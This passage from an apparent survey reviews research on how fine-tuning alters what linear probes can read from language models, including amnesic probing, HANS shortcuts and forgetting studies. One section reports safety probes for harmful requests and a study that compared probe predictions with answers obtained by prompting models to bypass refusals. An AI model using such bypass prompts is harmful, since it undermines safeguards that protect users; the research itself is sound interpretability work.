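Lee and Kondor give a more general version of this argument. If fine-tuning turned each vector *h* into *Ah* + *c*, where *A* is any invertible matrix and *c* a fixed vector, a linear probe with adjusted weights could reproduce all its old scores. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, a transformation of this kind links the final-layer vectors of any two models that give identical outputs on all inputs. But fine-tuning changes a model's outputs, so the theorem does not guarantee that a refitted probe will do as well as before.

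The argument also fails for probes that can use only some of the neurons. A rotation mixes neurons, so it can move a property out of the ones the probe uses. The sharp drops that Durrani and colleagues found in RoBERTa and XLNet with probes on the bottom 5% of neurons may therefore partly reflect a change in how the models spread the information across neurons.

A researcher can also try to map the new vectors back to the old ones instead of refitting the probe. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues did this in *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) with ResNet18, an image classifier they trained on a series of tasks. They used a separate network to extract recurring visual features from the model's representations after one task, then checked which were still active after later tasks. Many features that seemed to have disappeared became active again when a linear map translated the new representations into the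 old coordinates. Translation recovered less as the number of later tasks grew. Filus and colleagues counted a feature as lost only if it stayed inactive after translation and a linear classifier could not detect it at all, so their "decodable" category includes features that were barely readable. The method worked, but on images and in a different kind of network from a language model.

### How fine-tuning rearranges labels

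In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Yichu Zhou and Vivek Srikumar used a tool called DirectProbe to study how the vectors are arranged, which a probe's score doesn't show. DirectProbe sorts labelled vectors into clusters that each contain only one label and span regions that don't overlap. If there is one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, some labels are scattered among others and a linear classifier is not enough. The nouns and verbs that no straight line could separate would need at least three clusters for two labels.

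In BERT-tiny, a version of BERT with only two layers and 128 numbers per vector, parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging. That was still slightly more than the number of labels, so a linear classifier could not separate them perfectly. A nonlinear probe, in this case a small neural network, could already handle the scattered clusters, so its accuracy reflected little of this change, rising only from 90.76% to 91.67%. Similarly, for dependency relations, the number of clusters fell from 653 to 46, while the probe's accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

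In the 12-layer BERT, a linear classifier could already separate the labels for four of the five tasks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still increased every label's distance from its nearest neighbour, which Zhou and Srikumar measured as the widest gap that a linear boundary can leave between the two labels' clusters. They suggest that wider gaps leave room for more boundaries that fit the training data, which should help classifiers generalize.

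By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on one task could narrow the gaps that another task needs. Zhou and Srikumar tested this with the function of prepositions, a property with 40 labels. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and refitted the same kind of probe each time.

| Fine-tuning task | Labels that moved away from their nearest neighbour | Labels that moved closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
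|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it encourages the model to represent them more similarly. Probe accuracy on their functions fell by 4.5 points, but the 40 labels remained linearly separable. This loss fits none of the four cases neatly. The differences between prepositions had shrunk but not disappeared, and a probe trained on a limited sample placed its boundaries less reliably. More probing data might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, and description length can detect this kind of change. Separability alone is a weak test because, in 768 dimensions, a linear boundary can divide almost any set of 769 points, whatever their labels.

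Zhou and Srikumar also found that fine-tuning made the representations of training and test data less alike. They measured the distance between every pair of labels in each set, then calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. In BERT-small, which has four layers, this correlation fell for every task they measured. It fell most for preposition function, from 0.82 to 0.44. This was also the only case in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the task the model was fine-tuned on, from 86.26% to 85.08%. They conjecture that the divergence caused the drop in accuracy, but note that one case is not enough to draw a conclusion. For preposition role, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.54, but accuracy rose slightly.

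This divergence is also a problem for probing. A probe trained on sentences that the model saw during fine-tuning may do worse on new sentences because the model arranges their vectors differently, even if the property is equally readable in both sets. Researchers can avoid this by training the probe on text outside the fine-tuning data.

### Rotated directions and transferred probes

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) directly tested whether probes survive rotation in recent models, although the property he probed was not linguistic. He trained linear probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from safe ones, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two versions of the same base model. One was instruction-tuned, and the other was a "distilled" version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its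 reasoning model R1.

The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the average vector for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones, and measured the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's. The table gives the AUC on types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

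| Base model | Probe on base model | Successor | Rotation | Transferred probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
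| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the transferred probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. Refitted probes had a higher AUC than transferred ones in all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the rotation probably lowered the transferred probes' AUC slightly. Comparing transferred probes only with the base model hides this loss, because the successors' representations were slightly easier to separate than the base model's.

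Tsatsos also calculated how much of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts a transferred probe should keep. If the two sets of prompts formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation after a rotation by θ, or 87% at 30 degrees. For the distilled models, this formula gave 82% to 86%, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that refitted probes found. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was in directions to which the probe gives no weight. In the instruction-tuned models, some probes kept more than predicted and others less.

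The main limitation is the small data set. Tsatsos tested the probes on eight groups of prompts in turn, and any two of these tests shared most of their training data, so his intervals are too narrow. On a separate set of prompts from OR-Bench, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, which supports the main result.

AUC also depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If every score rose by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but more prompts would cross a fixed threshold. Something like this seems to have happened on OR-Bench, where the probes, at the default threshold, wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A part-of-speech probe assigns one of many labels, and its accuracy depends on where the boundaries between them are. Its score might therefore fall more than the AUC of these safety probes after a rotation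 of the same size.

Earlier evidence on instruction tuning was more mixed. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained linear probes on three base models to predict the models' numerical answers to questions that the instruction-tuned versions often refuse. They then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned versions and compared the predictions with the answers those versions gave when prompted to bypass their refusals. The probes transferred well in some cases but did much worse in others, especially on questions about political figures and invented names. In many of these weaker cases, a probe trained directly on the instruction-tuned model also did poorly, so the poor transfer does not show that tuning moved the information.

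### Behaviour can change long before representations

A model may stop producing a construction but still be able to interpret it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* with an artificial grammar, where they knew the structure of every sequence and could remove chosen rules.

The grammar starts with one symbol and expands each symbol into two others, four times over, to produce 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol can expand in six interchangeable ways, much as a speaker can phrase the same idea in several ways. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. The new data omitted the other three but did not contradict them.

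They tracked three things during fine-tuning:

- how often the model used deleted rules in the sequences it generated
- how similar its representation of a sequence remained after they replaced a kept rule with an equivalent deleted one
- how well it predicted the last token when the earlier part of the sequence used deleted rules.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output quickly fell from one half to almost zero. The similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1 for orders of magnitude longer, and throughout that time the model still used deleted rules in the context to make good predictions. The similarity and the predictions then got worse at about the same time.

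Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how weights move. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to η*t* after *t* steps, where η is the learning rate. If the updates are random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for updates in the same direction and 1/η² for random ones. Across three learning rates, the number of steps needed to suppress deleted rules scaled as 1/η, and the number needed to change representations scaled as 1/η². Reducing the learning rate to a tenth would thus make the suppression take ten times as many steps and the representational change a hundred times as many.

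A second experiment supports this account. Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, but its representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. The slow deterioration therefore seems to come from accumulated noise in the updates. This fits Mehrafarin and colleagues' finding that losses in probe scores grow with the number of updates, although they did not test the cause.

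Luo and colleagues also used linear probes to identify a symbol from the model's hidden states. They fitted a probe at every layer and kept the best result, which guards against mistaking information that moved to another layer for information that was lost. But they trained the probes only on kept rules and tested them on deleted ones. A low score could therefore mean that the model now represented the deleted rules differently, in a way that a probe trained on those rules could still decode.

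The retraining test is more informative. Luo and colleagues retrained checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning on the full grammar and measured how long the deleted rules took to return. At checkpoints between the fast suppression and the slow change, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. By the latest checkpoint, this advantage remained only at the top level. Relearning began to slow while the probes still scored close to 100%, because longer fine-tuning also made the deleted rules less likely and the model had to undo that. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a representation is gone. These relearning results come from a single training run.

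The separation was much narrower in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on text that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped generating French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps. At step 100, it could recover French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onward, recovery took nearly as long as it took a model trained only on English to learn French. One epoch on MNLI takes about 12,000 updates at a batch size of 32, so if BERT behaved similarly, ordinary fine-tuning could easily continue long enough to make recovery slow. The models and learning rates differ too much to be sure.

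Luo and colleagues found a similar separation only in some cases in two larger models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the artificial grammar, unlike in real languages, every sequence has exactly one possible structure. Fine-tuning on a narrower version of the pretraining data also differs from learning a new task such as sentiment classification.

### Facts hidden by a shared shift

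Fine-tuning can also hide information by moving many representations in the same direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026, *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*) studied this with invented biographies containing facts such as a person's employer and place of birth. They trained an eight-layer transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, and split the possible answers in half, one half for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

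The model's recall of the facts about group A fell from almost 100% to 12%, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although group A never appeared in the fine-tuning data. At the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. The model could still tell these facts apart, but it had become biased toward the other half of the answers. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the sharp drop.

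To separate the two effects, Palit and colleagues divided the change in the model's raw answer scores *z* for each old fact *a* into two parts:

*z*ₐ(*t*) − *z*ₐ(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v*ₐ(*t*)

Here *c*(*t*) is the average change for all of group A's facts of the same type, and *v*ₐ(*t*) is what remains for that particular fact. Subtracting *c*(*t*) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

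A refitted linear probe would make the same correction. If fine-tuning adds a fixed vector *c* to every representation, a linear score *w*·*h* + *b* changes by *w*·*c* for every input, and refitting can cancel this by subtracting *w*·*c* from *b*. A transferred probe, or the model's own output layer, keeps the old *b*, so its predictions can be badly wrong. Changes specific to each fact are harder to undo because no single correction works for all of them.

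Palit and colleagues attribute the recovery to normalization, a step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. At first, the shared shift helps the model favour the correct half of the answers for the new people. But with the length fixed, a larger shift shrinks the part of the vector that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has started to learn the individual new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so further training reduces it and the old facts return. In a simplified model without normalization, the old facts never returned.

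They then tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, on 422 facts, of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people or real but little-known products. To remove the shared shift, they took the total change in each weight matrix since fine-tuning began and subtracted its largest component. As a control, they subtracted a random component of the same size. The table gives the percentage of old facts that the model recalled.

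| New facts | Training steps | After fine-tuning | Largest component removed | Random component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

Most of the old facts that the model seemed to have forgotten were therefore still stored in it. At step 400, the correction also lowered recall of the new facts about invented people from 90% to 40%, but it did more than undo the training. For real products, the corrected model recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones, whereas the uncorrected model recalled 72% of the old facts when it had learned the same share of new ones.

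With real products, the old facts did not return on their own, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training does not reverse it. However, the two sets of new facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. They also chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones, which favours a shared shift.

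Both studies measured forgetting mainly through the model's outputs, where a shared shift or a suppressed rule can look like a total loss. The probing losses in BERT come from refitted probes, which already correct for a shared shift, so the losses must have another cause, such as weaker differences between labels, nonlinear encoding or the slower erosion that both studies found.

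## Does a fine-tuned model use the linguistic information a probe can find?

A fine-tuned model often does not use the linguistic information a probe can find. A probe shows that the model encodes a property, but the model uses that property only if its predictions depend on it. If they don't, a high probe score is no reason to expect good performance on unfamiliar data, and losing the property cannot explain a failure.

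### Failures on HANS despite readable syntax

HANS tests for three shortcuts that a model may use to judge whether one sentence entails another, with 10,000 examples for each. The word-overlap shortcut accepts any sentence made of words from the first, so it wrongly accepts "The lawyer visited the doctors" from "The doctors visited the lawyer". The other two are narrower. The subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken stretch of the first sentence, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The constituent shortcut accepts any complete phrase or clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its examples.

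McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, and it got 84% of MNLI's test set right. The table shows its percentage accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

| Shortcut | Examples where the shortcut is right | Examples where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

People recruited online got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists got 97%. The online participants did about equally well whether or not the correct answer was "entailment", so these shortcuts probably did not cause their mistakes.

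To reject the example about the doctors and the lawyer, a model has to tell who visited whom. Merchant and colleagues could still find this kind of information with probes after MNLI training, but their probes used the words' own vectors, not the CLS vector that the output layer uses. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that MNLI training made swapped words much harder for a linear probe to detect at the last layer. BERT may therefore still represent who did what in its word vectors without that information reaching the CLS vector.

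*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanations for the failures. Either pretrained BERT lacks the necessary syntactic information, or it has the information but MNLI contains too few examples that show how to apply it. If the second is right, a few examples of one construction should improve performance on others.

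They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and added the new pairs to the training data. With 405 extra pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. With 1,215 extra pairs, its accuracy on all HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%. The 28% is higher than the figure in the table because accuracy on HANS varies between training runs. Accuracy also rose on constructions the added pairs did not target, from 33% to 83% for relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases. Adding randomly shuffled sentences did not help.

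A few hundred examples could hardly have taught BERT the syntax of relative clauses, so it must have had most of that information already. Accuracy on passives reached only 13%, however, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretrained representation of passives may be too weak. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the extra pairs, which were present throughout fine-tuning, protected syntactic information that training on MNLI alone would have erased. Merchant and colleagues found only small probing losses, which makes that less likely.

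### Why a readable property can have no effect

Suppose a sentence pair's vector has two numbers. The first measures word overlap, and the second is positive if the subject and object keep their roles and negative if they swap. An output layer with weights (3, 0) computes its entailment score from the first number alone. A probe learns its own weights, so it can learn (0, 1) and detect swaps perfectly. If fine-tuning then set the second number to zero, the probe would fail, but the model's answers would stay the same on any data.

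BERT's output layer has plenty of room for such unused information. After training on MNLI, a change δ in the CLS vector leaves all three label scores unchanged if

*W*δ = 0

where *W* is the layer's weight matrix. Because *W* has only three rows, the changes that satisfy this equation fill at least 765 of the 768 dimensions. A linear probe can read all 768. At lower layers, information has more ways to affect the output, because later layers can still combine it with other information. A network can also use a property on some inputs and ignore it on others, so a test on in-distribution data may miss a use that matters only for OOD data.

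### Properties that are useless for the task

Fine-tuning may not remove linguistic information that a model learned in pretraining, even if the new task doesn't need it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by holding a linguistic property constant, so that it could not help with the task. They selected the MNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training examples. They made similar datasets in which every subject or every direct object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of MNLI.

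The models were older, non-transformer sentence encoders that started from pretrained word vectors. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for one of them, a recurrent network that averaged its states. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Trained on a random sample | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

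Across four encoders and three properties, making a property useless for the task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the recurrent network on all of MNLI, the probe for tense scored 82.5% with pretrained vectors and 61.4% with random ones.

A network can encode information that is irrelevant to its task, even without pretraining. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had a model decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at random into half the strings. The model solved the task perfectly, and a probe on its representations was 90.3% accurate at detecting whether a string contained a *c*. Smaller models encoded the *c* less well, which suggests that spare capacity makes a model more likely to encode irrelevant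 information.

A property can even become easier to read while the model relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied training methods that discourage shortcuts. One method first trains a small, weak model, which tends to learn the shortcuts. It then trains BERT with the loss

−(1 − *p*ᵦ)^γ log *p*ₘ

where *p*ₘ and *p*ᵦ are the probabilities that BERT and the weak model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Examples that the weak model already gets right therefore count for less. Mendelson and Belinkov then probed the CLS vector for whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first.

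| Model | Probe accuracy for word overlap (%) | Compression | Accuracy on HANS where overlap fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 77.4 | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning against shortcuts | 93.6 | 4.8 | 75.3 |

One possible reason is that a model has to detect word overlap to discount it. Whatever the reason, a researcher who used the probe score to measure reliance on the shortcut would have concluded that the more robust model relied on it more.

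### Amnesic probing

A more direct test of use is to remove a property from the representations and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always choosing the most common label.
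4. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

If the classifier uses one direction *w* of length 1, the second step replaces each vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

so that *w* · *h*′ is zero. The classifier then gets the same score for every word and can no longer tell the labels apart.

Removing any large part of a vector is likely to harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They count a property as used only if removing it does more harm than the random removal. As a second control, they gave the model back the property's true labels and retrained its output layer. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

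The test measured how well pretrained BERT predicted the words of a text from its last layer. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the words it had to predict. The other figures are also percentages, except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
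|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe found the start of a phrase more accurately than it found dependency labels, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. However, they tested only six properties, so they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

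When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from its representations lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing random directions instead lowered it only to 54.6%. The drop was largest for function words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

The results also depend on the layer. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did affect BERT's predictions, so BERT may use this information in its middle layers but not at the end. Later layers could also recover much of the information that Elazar and colleagues had removed from earlier ones, so the procedure had kept linear classifiers from finding the information but had not destroyed all of it.

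### Objections to removing information

Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 dimensions to eliminate information about dependency labels, which left the model only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared the original method with two that change the vectors less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of words without that label to the average vector of words with it. LEACE removes all linear information about the labels while changing the vectors as little as possible. In each table cell, the number before the slash is BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, and the number after it is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

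| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For dependency labels this is unsurprising because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 779 directions, and that many random directions would normally cover all 768 dimensions and leave nothing. The gentler methods support the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties to predict words, but their effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with about 85 for the original method.

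A probe may also rely on features that merely correlate with the property, and a gentler method does not solve this problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They analysed classifiers trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two labels. If task features also separate the hardest examples, giving those features some weight widens the gap.

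For example, suppose the first number in a vector encodes a task feature and the second encodes the property to be removed. A probe that uses both numbers might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction from the vector (1, 2) gives (−0.32, 0.24). A model whose answer depends only on the sign of the first number would now give the opposite answer, although it never used the property.

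Kumar and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to decide whether one MNLI sentence contradicts another. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so to keep the model from relying on them, they trained it only on examples with the same value for negation. They then removed negation by the original method, using data in which it was correlated with contradiction to varying degrees. With any correlation, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded from this drop that the model relied on negation.

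Removing random directions would not reveal this error, because the targeted removal does destroy something the model needs. Differences between averages can also include correlated features, so mean projection and LEACE can remove those features too. Balancing the data helps, since RoBERTa's accuracy did not collapse when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. But many linguistic properties are correlated in ordinary text, and balancing all of them is hard.

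### Evidence that models use what probes find

Changing a property instead of deleting it allows a more specific test, because the researcher can predict how the model's answer should change. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports that altering a model's encoded information about relative clauses changed how it predicts agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". It also describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used the errors of an agreement probe to adjust a language model's internal states, which changed the model's behaviour and improved its predictions.

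These results are the best evidence that some of the information probes detect affects a model's predictions, but each property needs to be tested separately in each model. In 2021 work by Mycal Tucker and colleagues, altering the information a probe had identified changed behaviour in the expected way for some models and probes, but not all.

The amnesic experiments of Elazar and Dobrzeniecka also used pretrained BERT and word prediction. Their results may not hold for fine-tuned models, because a new task can change which properties matter. BERT needs part of speech to choose between "the" and "say", but may not need it to judge whether a review is positive.

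### Probe scores and grammar tests across 32 models

If probes measure the syntax that models use, models with higher probe scores should do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open-weight pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Mistral and RoBERTa. They trained three kinds of probe to recover syntax trees: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that identifies the word each word depends on.

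The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair only one sentence is acceptable, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted the regression

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + ε

where *y* is a model's accuracy on BLiMP, *x* is the share of links that the probe recovers in the acceptable sentences, and ε is the error. Adjusted *R*² is roughly the share of the variation in *y* that the probe score explains, and it can fall slightly below zero.

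| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the probes significantly predicted accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately, the two structural probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, where a word like "herself" has to match the word it refers to. They explained 27% and 36% of the variation in accuracy. But a control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning instead of syntax, explained 30% of the variation on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation like this can arise without syntax being the cause.

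They also compared the probe and the model on individual sentences. In the example about the prints, the important link is between "prints" and "aggravate". For most models, on three of four difficult test sets, the probe found such a link but the model got the pair wrong, or the reverse, in about 40% to 60% of cases. Some of these mismatches may be due to probe errors, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes tend to attach a verb to a nearby noun in sentences of this kind.

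With only 32 data points, the regressions cannot rule out a modest relationship. If the slope of 0.133 were real, a model whose probe recovered 10 percentage points more links would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, any of which could hide a link between probe scores and behaviour. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning holds the architecture and pretraining constant, so a change in probe scores could still predict a change in behaviour, even though probe scores do not predict differences in behaviour between models.

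## Do larger probing losses go with worse performance on unfamiliar data?

The available evidence does not show that larger probing losses go with worse performance on unfamiliar data. Waldis and colleagues measured both in five fine-tuned models and found large probing losses, but these had no clear relationship with performance on unfamiliar topics. BERT models fine-tuned in different ways also get very different scores on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts, even though their linguistic probe scores are almost equal.

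### Five models before and after stance detection

Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa on stance detection. They trained separate copies of each model for an in-topic set-up, where the training and test arguments shared topics, and a cross-topic set-up of the same size, where the topics differed. They then refitted linear probes for part of speech, dependencies and entities.

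The table gives the average probing loss over the three properties, the models' F1 on stance detection and the resulting generalization gap.

| Model | Probing loss, in-topic | Probing loss, cross-topic | Stance F1, in-topic | Stance F1, cross-topic | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 30.8 | 15.8 | 55.4 | 51.4 | 4.0 |
| BART | 17.8 | 18.6 | 69.8 | 61.9 | 7.9 |
| BERT | 10.4 | 8.2 | 67.2 | 56.6 | 10.6 |
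| DeBERTa | 15.8 | 19.5 | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.2 |
| RoBERTa | 27.2 | 23.5 | 68.9 | 55.5 | 13.4 |
| Mean | 20.4 | 17.1 | 66.3 | 56.3 | 10.0 |

The probes lost more on the two syntactic properties than on entities. The next table averages over the five models.

| Property | Score before in-topic fine-tuning | Loss, in-topic | Loss, cross-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 72.4 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
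| Dependencies | 32.7 | 16.6 | 13.0 |
| Entities | 48.0 | 12.1 | 9.1 |

In-topic fine-tuning lowered probing scores by about 51% of their starting values for dependencies, 45% for part of speech and 25% for entities. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the models were acquiring semantic abilities, which stance detection requires. BERT's entity score rose slightly, by 1.0 point after in-topic fine-tuning and 0.6 after cross-topic fine-tuning.

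These losses are far larger than the few points that most studies of BERT report. One reason is that Waldis and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A probe that stops recognizing a few rare labels can therefore lose many points while still labelling most words correctly. Before fine-tuning, the part-of-speech probe on BERT labelled 89.2% of words correctly but had a macro F1 of only 68.5. After in-topic fine-tuning, DeBERTa's entity score fell by 60.8 points for ordinal numbers such as "first" but by only 8.3 for people's names.

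The way the data was split may also have made the losses larger. The probes used the same splits as the fine-tuning, so they were trained on sentences the model had already seen and tested on new ones. Zhou and Srikumar's results suggest that this mismatch alone can lower a probe's score.

Even the largest losses left a good deal of linguistic information in the model. ALBERT's part-of-speech score fell from 80.2 to 40.0 after in-topic fine-tuning, but a probe on a randomly initialized ALBERT scored only 3.4.

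Waldis and colleagues conclude that in-topic fine-tuning erases more linguistic information than cross-topic fine-tuning. That difference comes almost entirely from ALBERT. Without it, the average loss is 17.8 points in-topic and 17.5 cross-topic, and BART and DeBERTa lost more in the cross-topic set-up. In-topic fine-tuning changed ALBERT a great deal but didn't help it much with the task, perhaps because some of the training runs failed. Its stance F1 after fine-tuning was only 0.6 points higher than that of a linear classifier on the frozen pretrained model, while the other four models gained 9 to 17 points.

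The published figures for RoBERTa are also inconsistent. Its losses on the three properties average 32.7 in-topic and 29.3 cross-topic, but the table gives averages of 27.2 and 23.5. The published means for each property across the five models agree with the lower figures, so the errors are probably in RoBERTa's individual entries. The calculations below use the published averages.

### The correlation across the five models

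Waldis and colleagues write that they correlate the probing changes with the generalization gap, but they report no coefficient. The correlations here are new calculations from their published figures. For a probing loss *x* and a generalization gap *y*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over the five models. For cross-topic fine-tuning, this gives 31.1/√(129.9 × 70.0), or about +0.33. The last column of the table shows how far the result moves when one model is left out.

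| Quantities compared | All five models | Leaving out one model |
|---|---|---|
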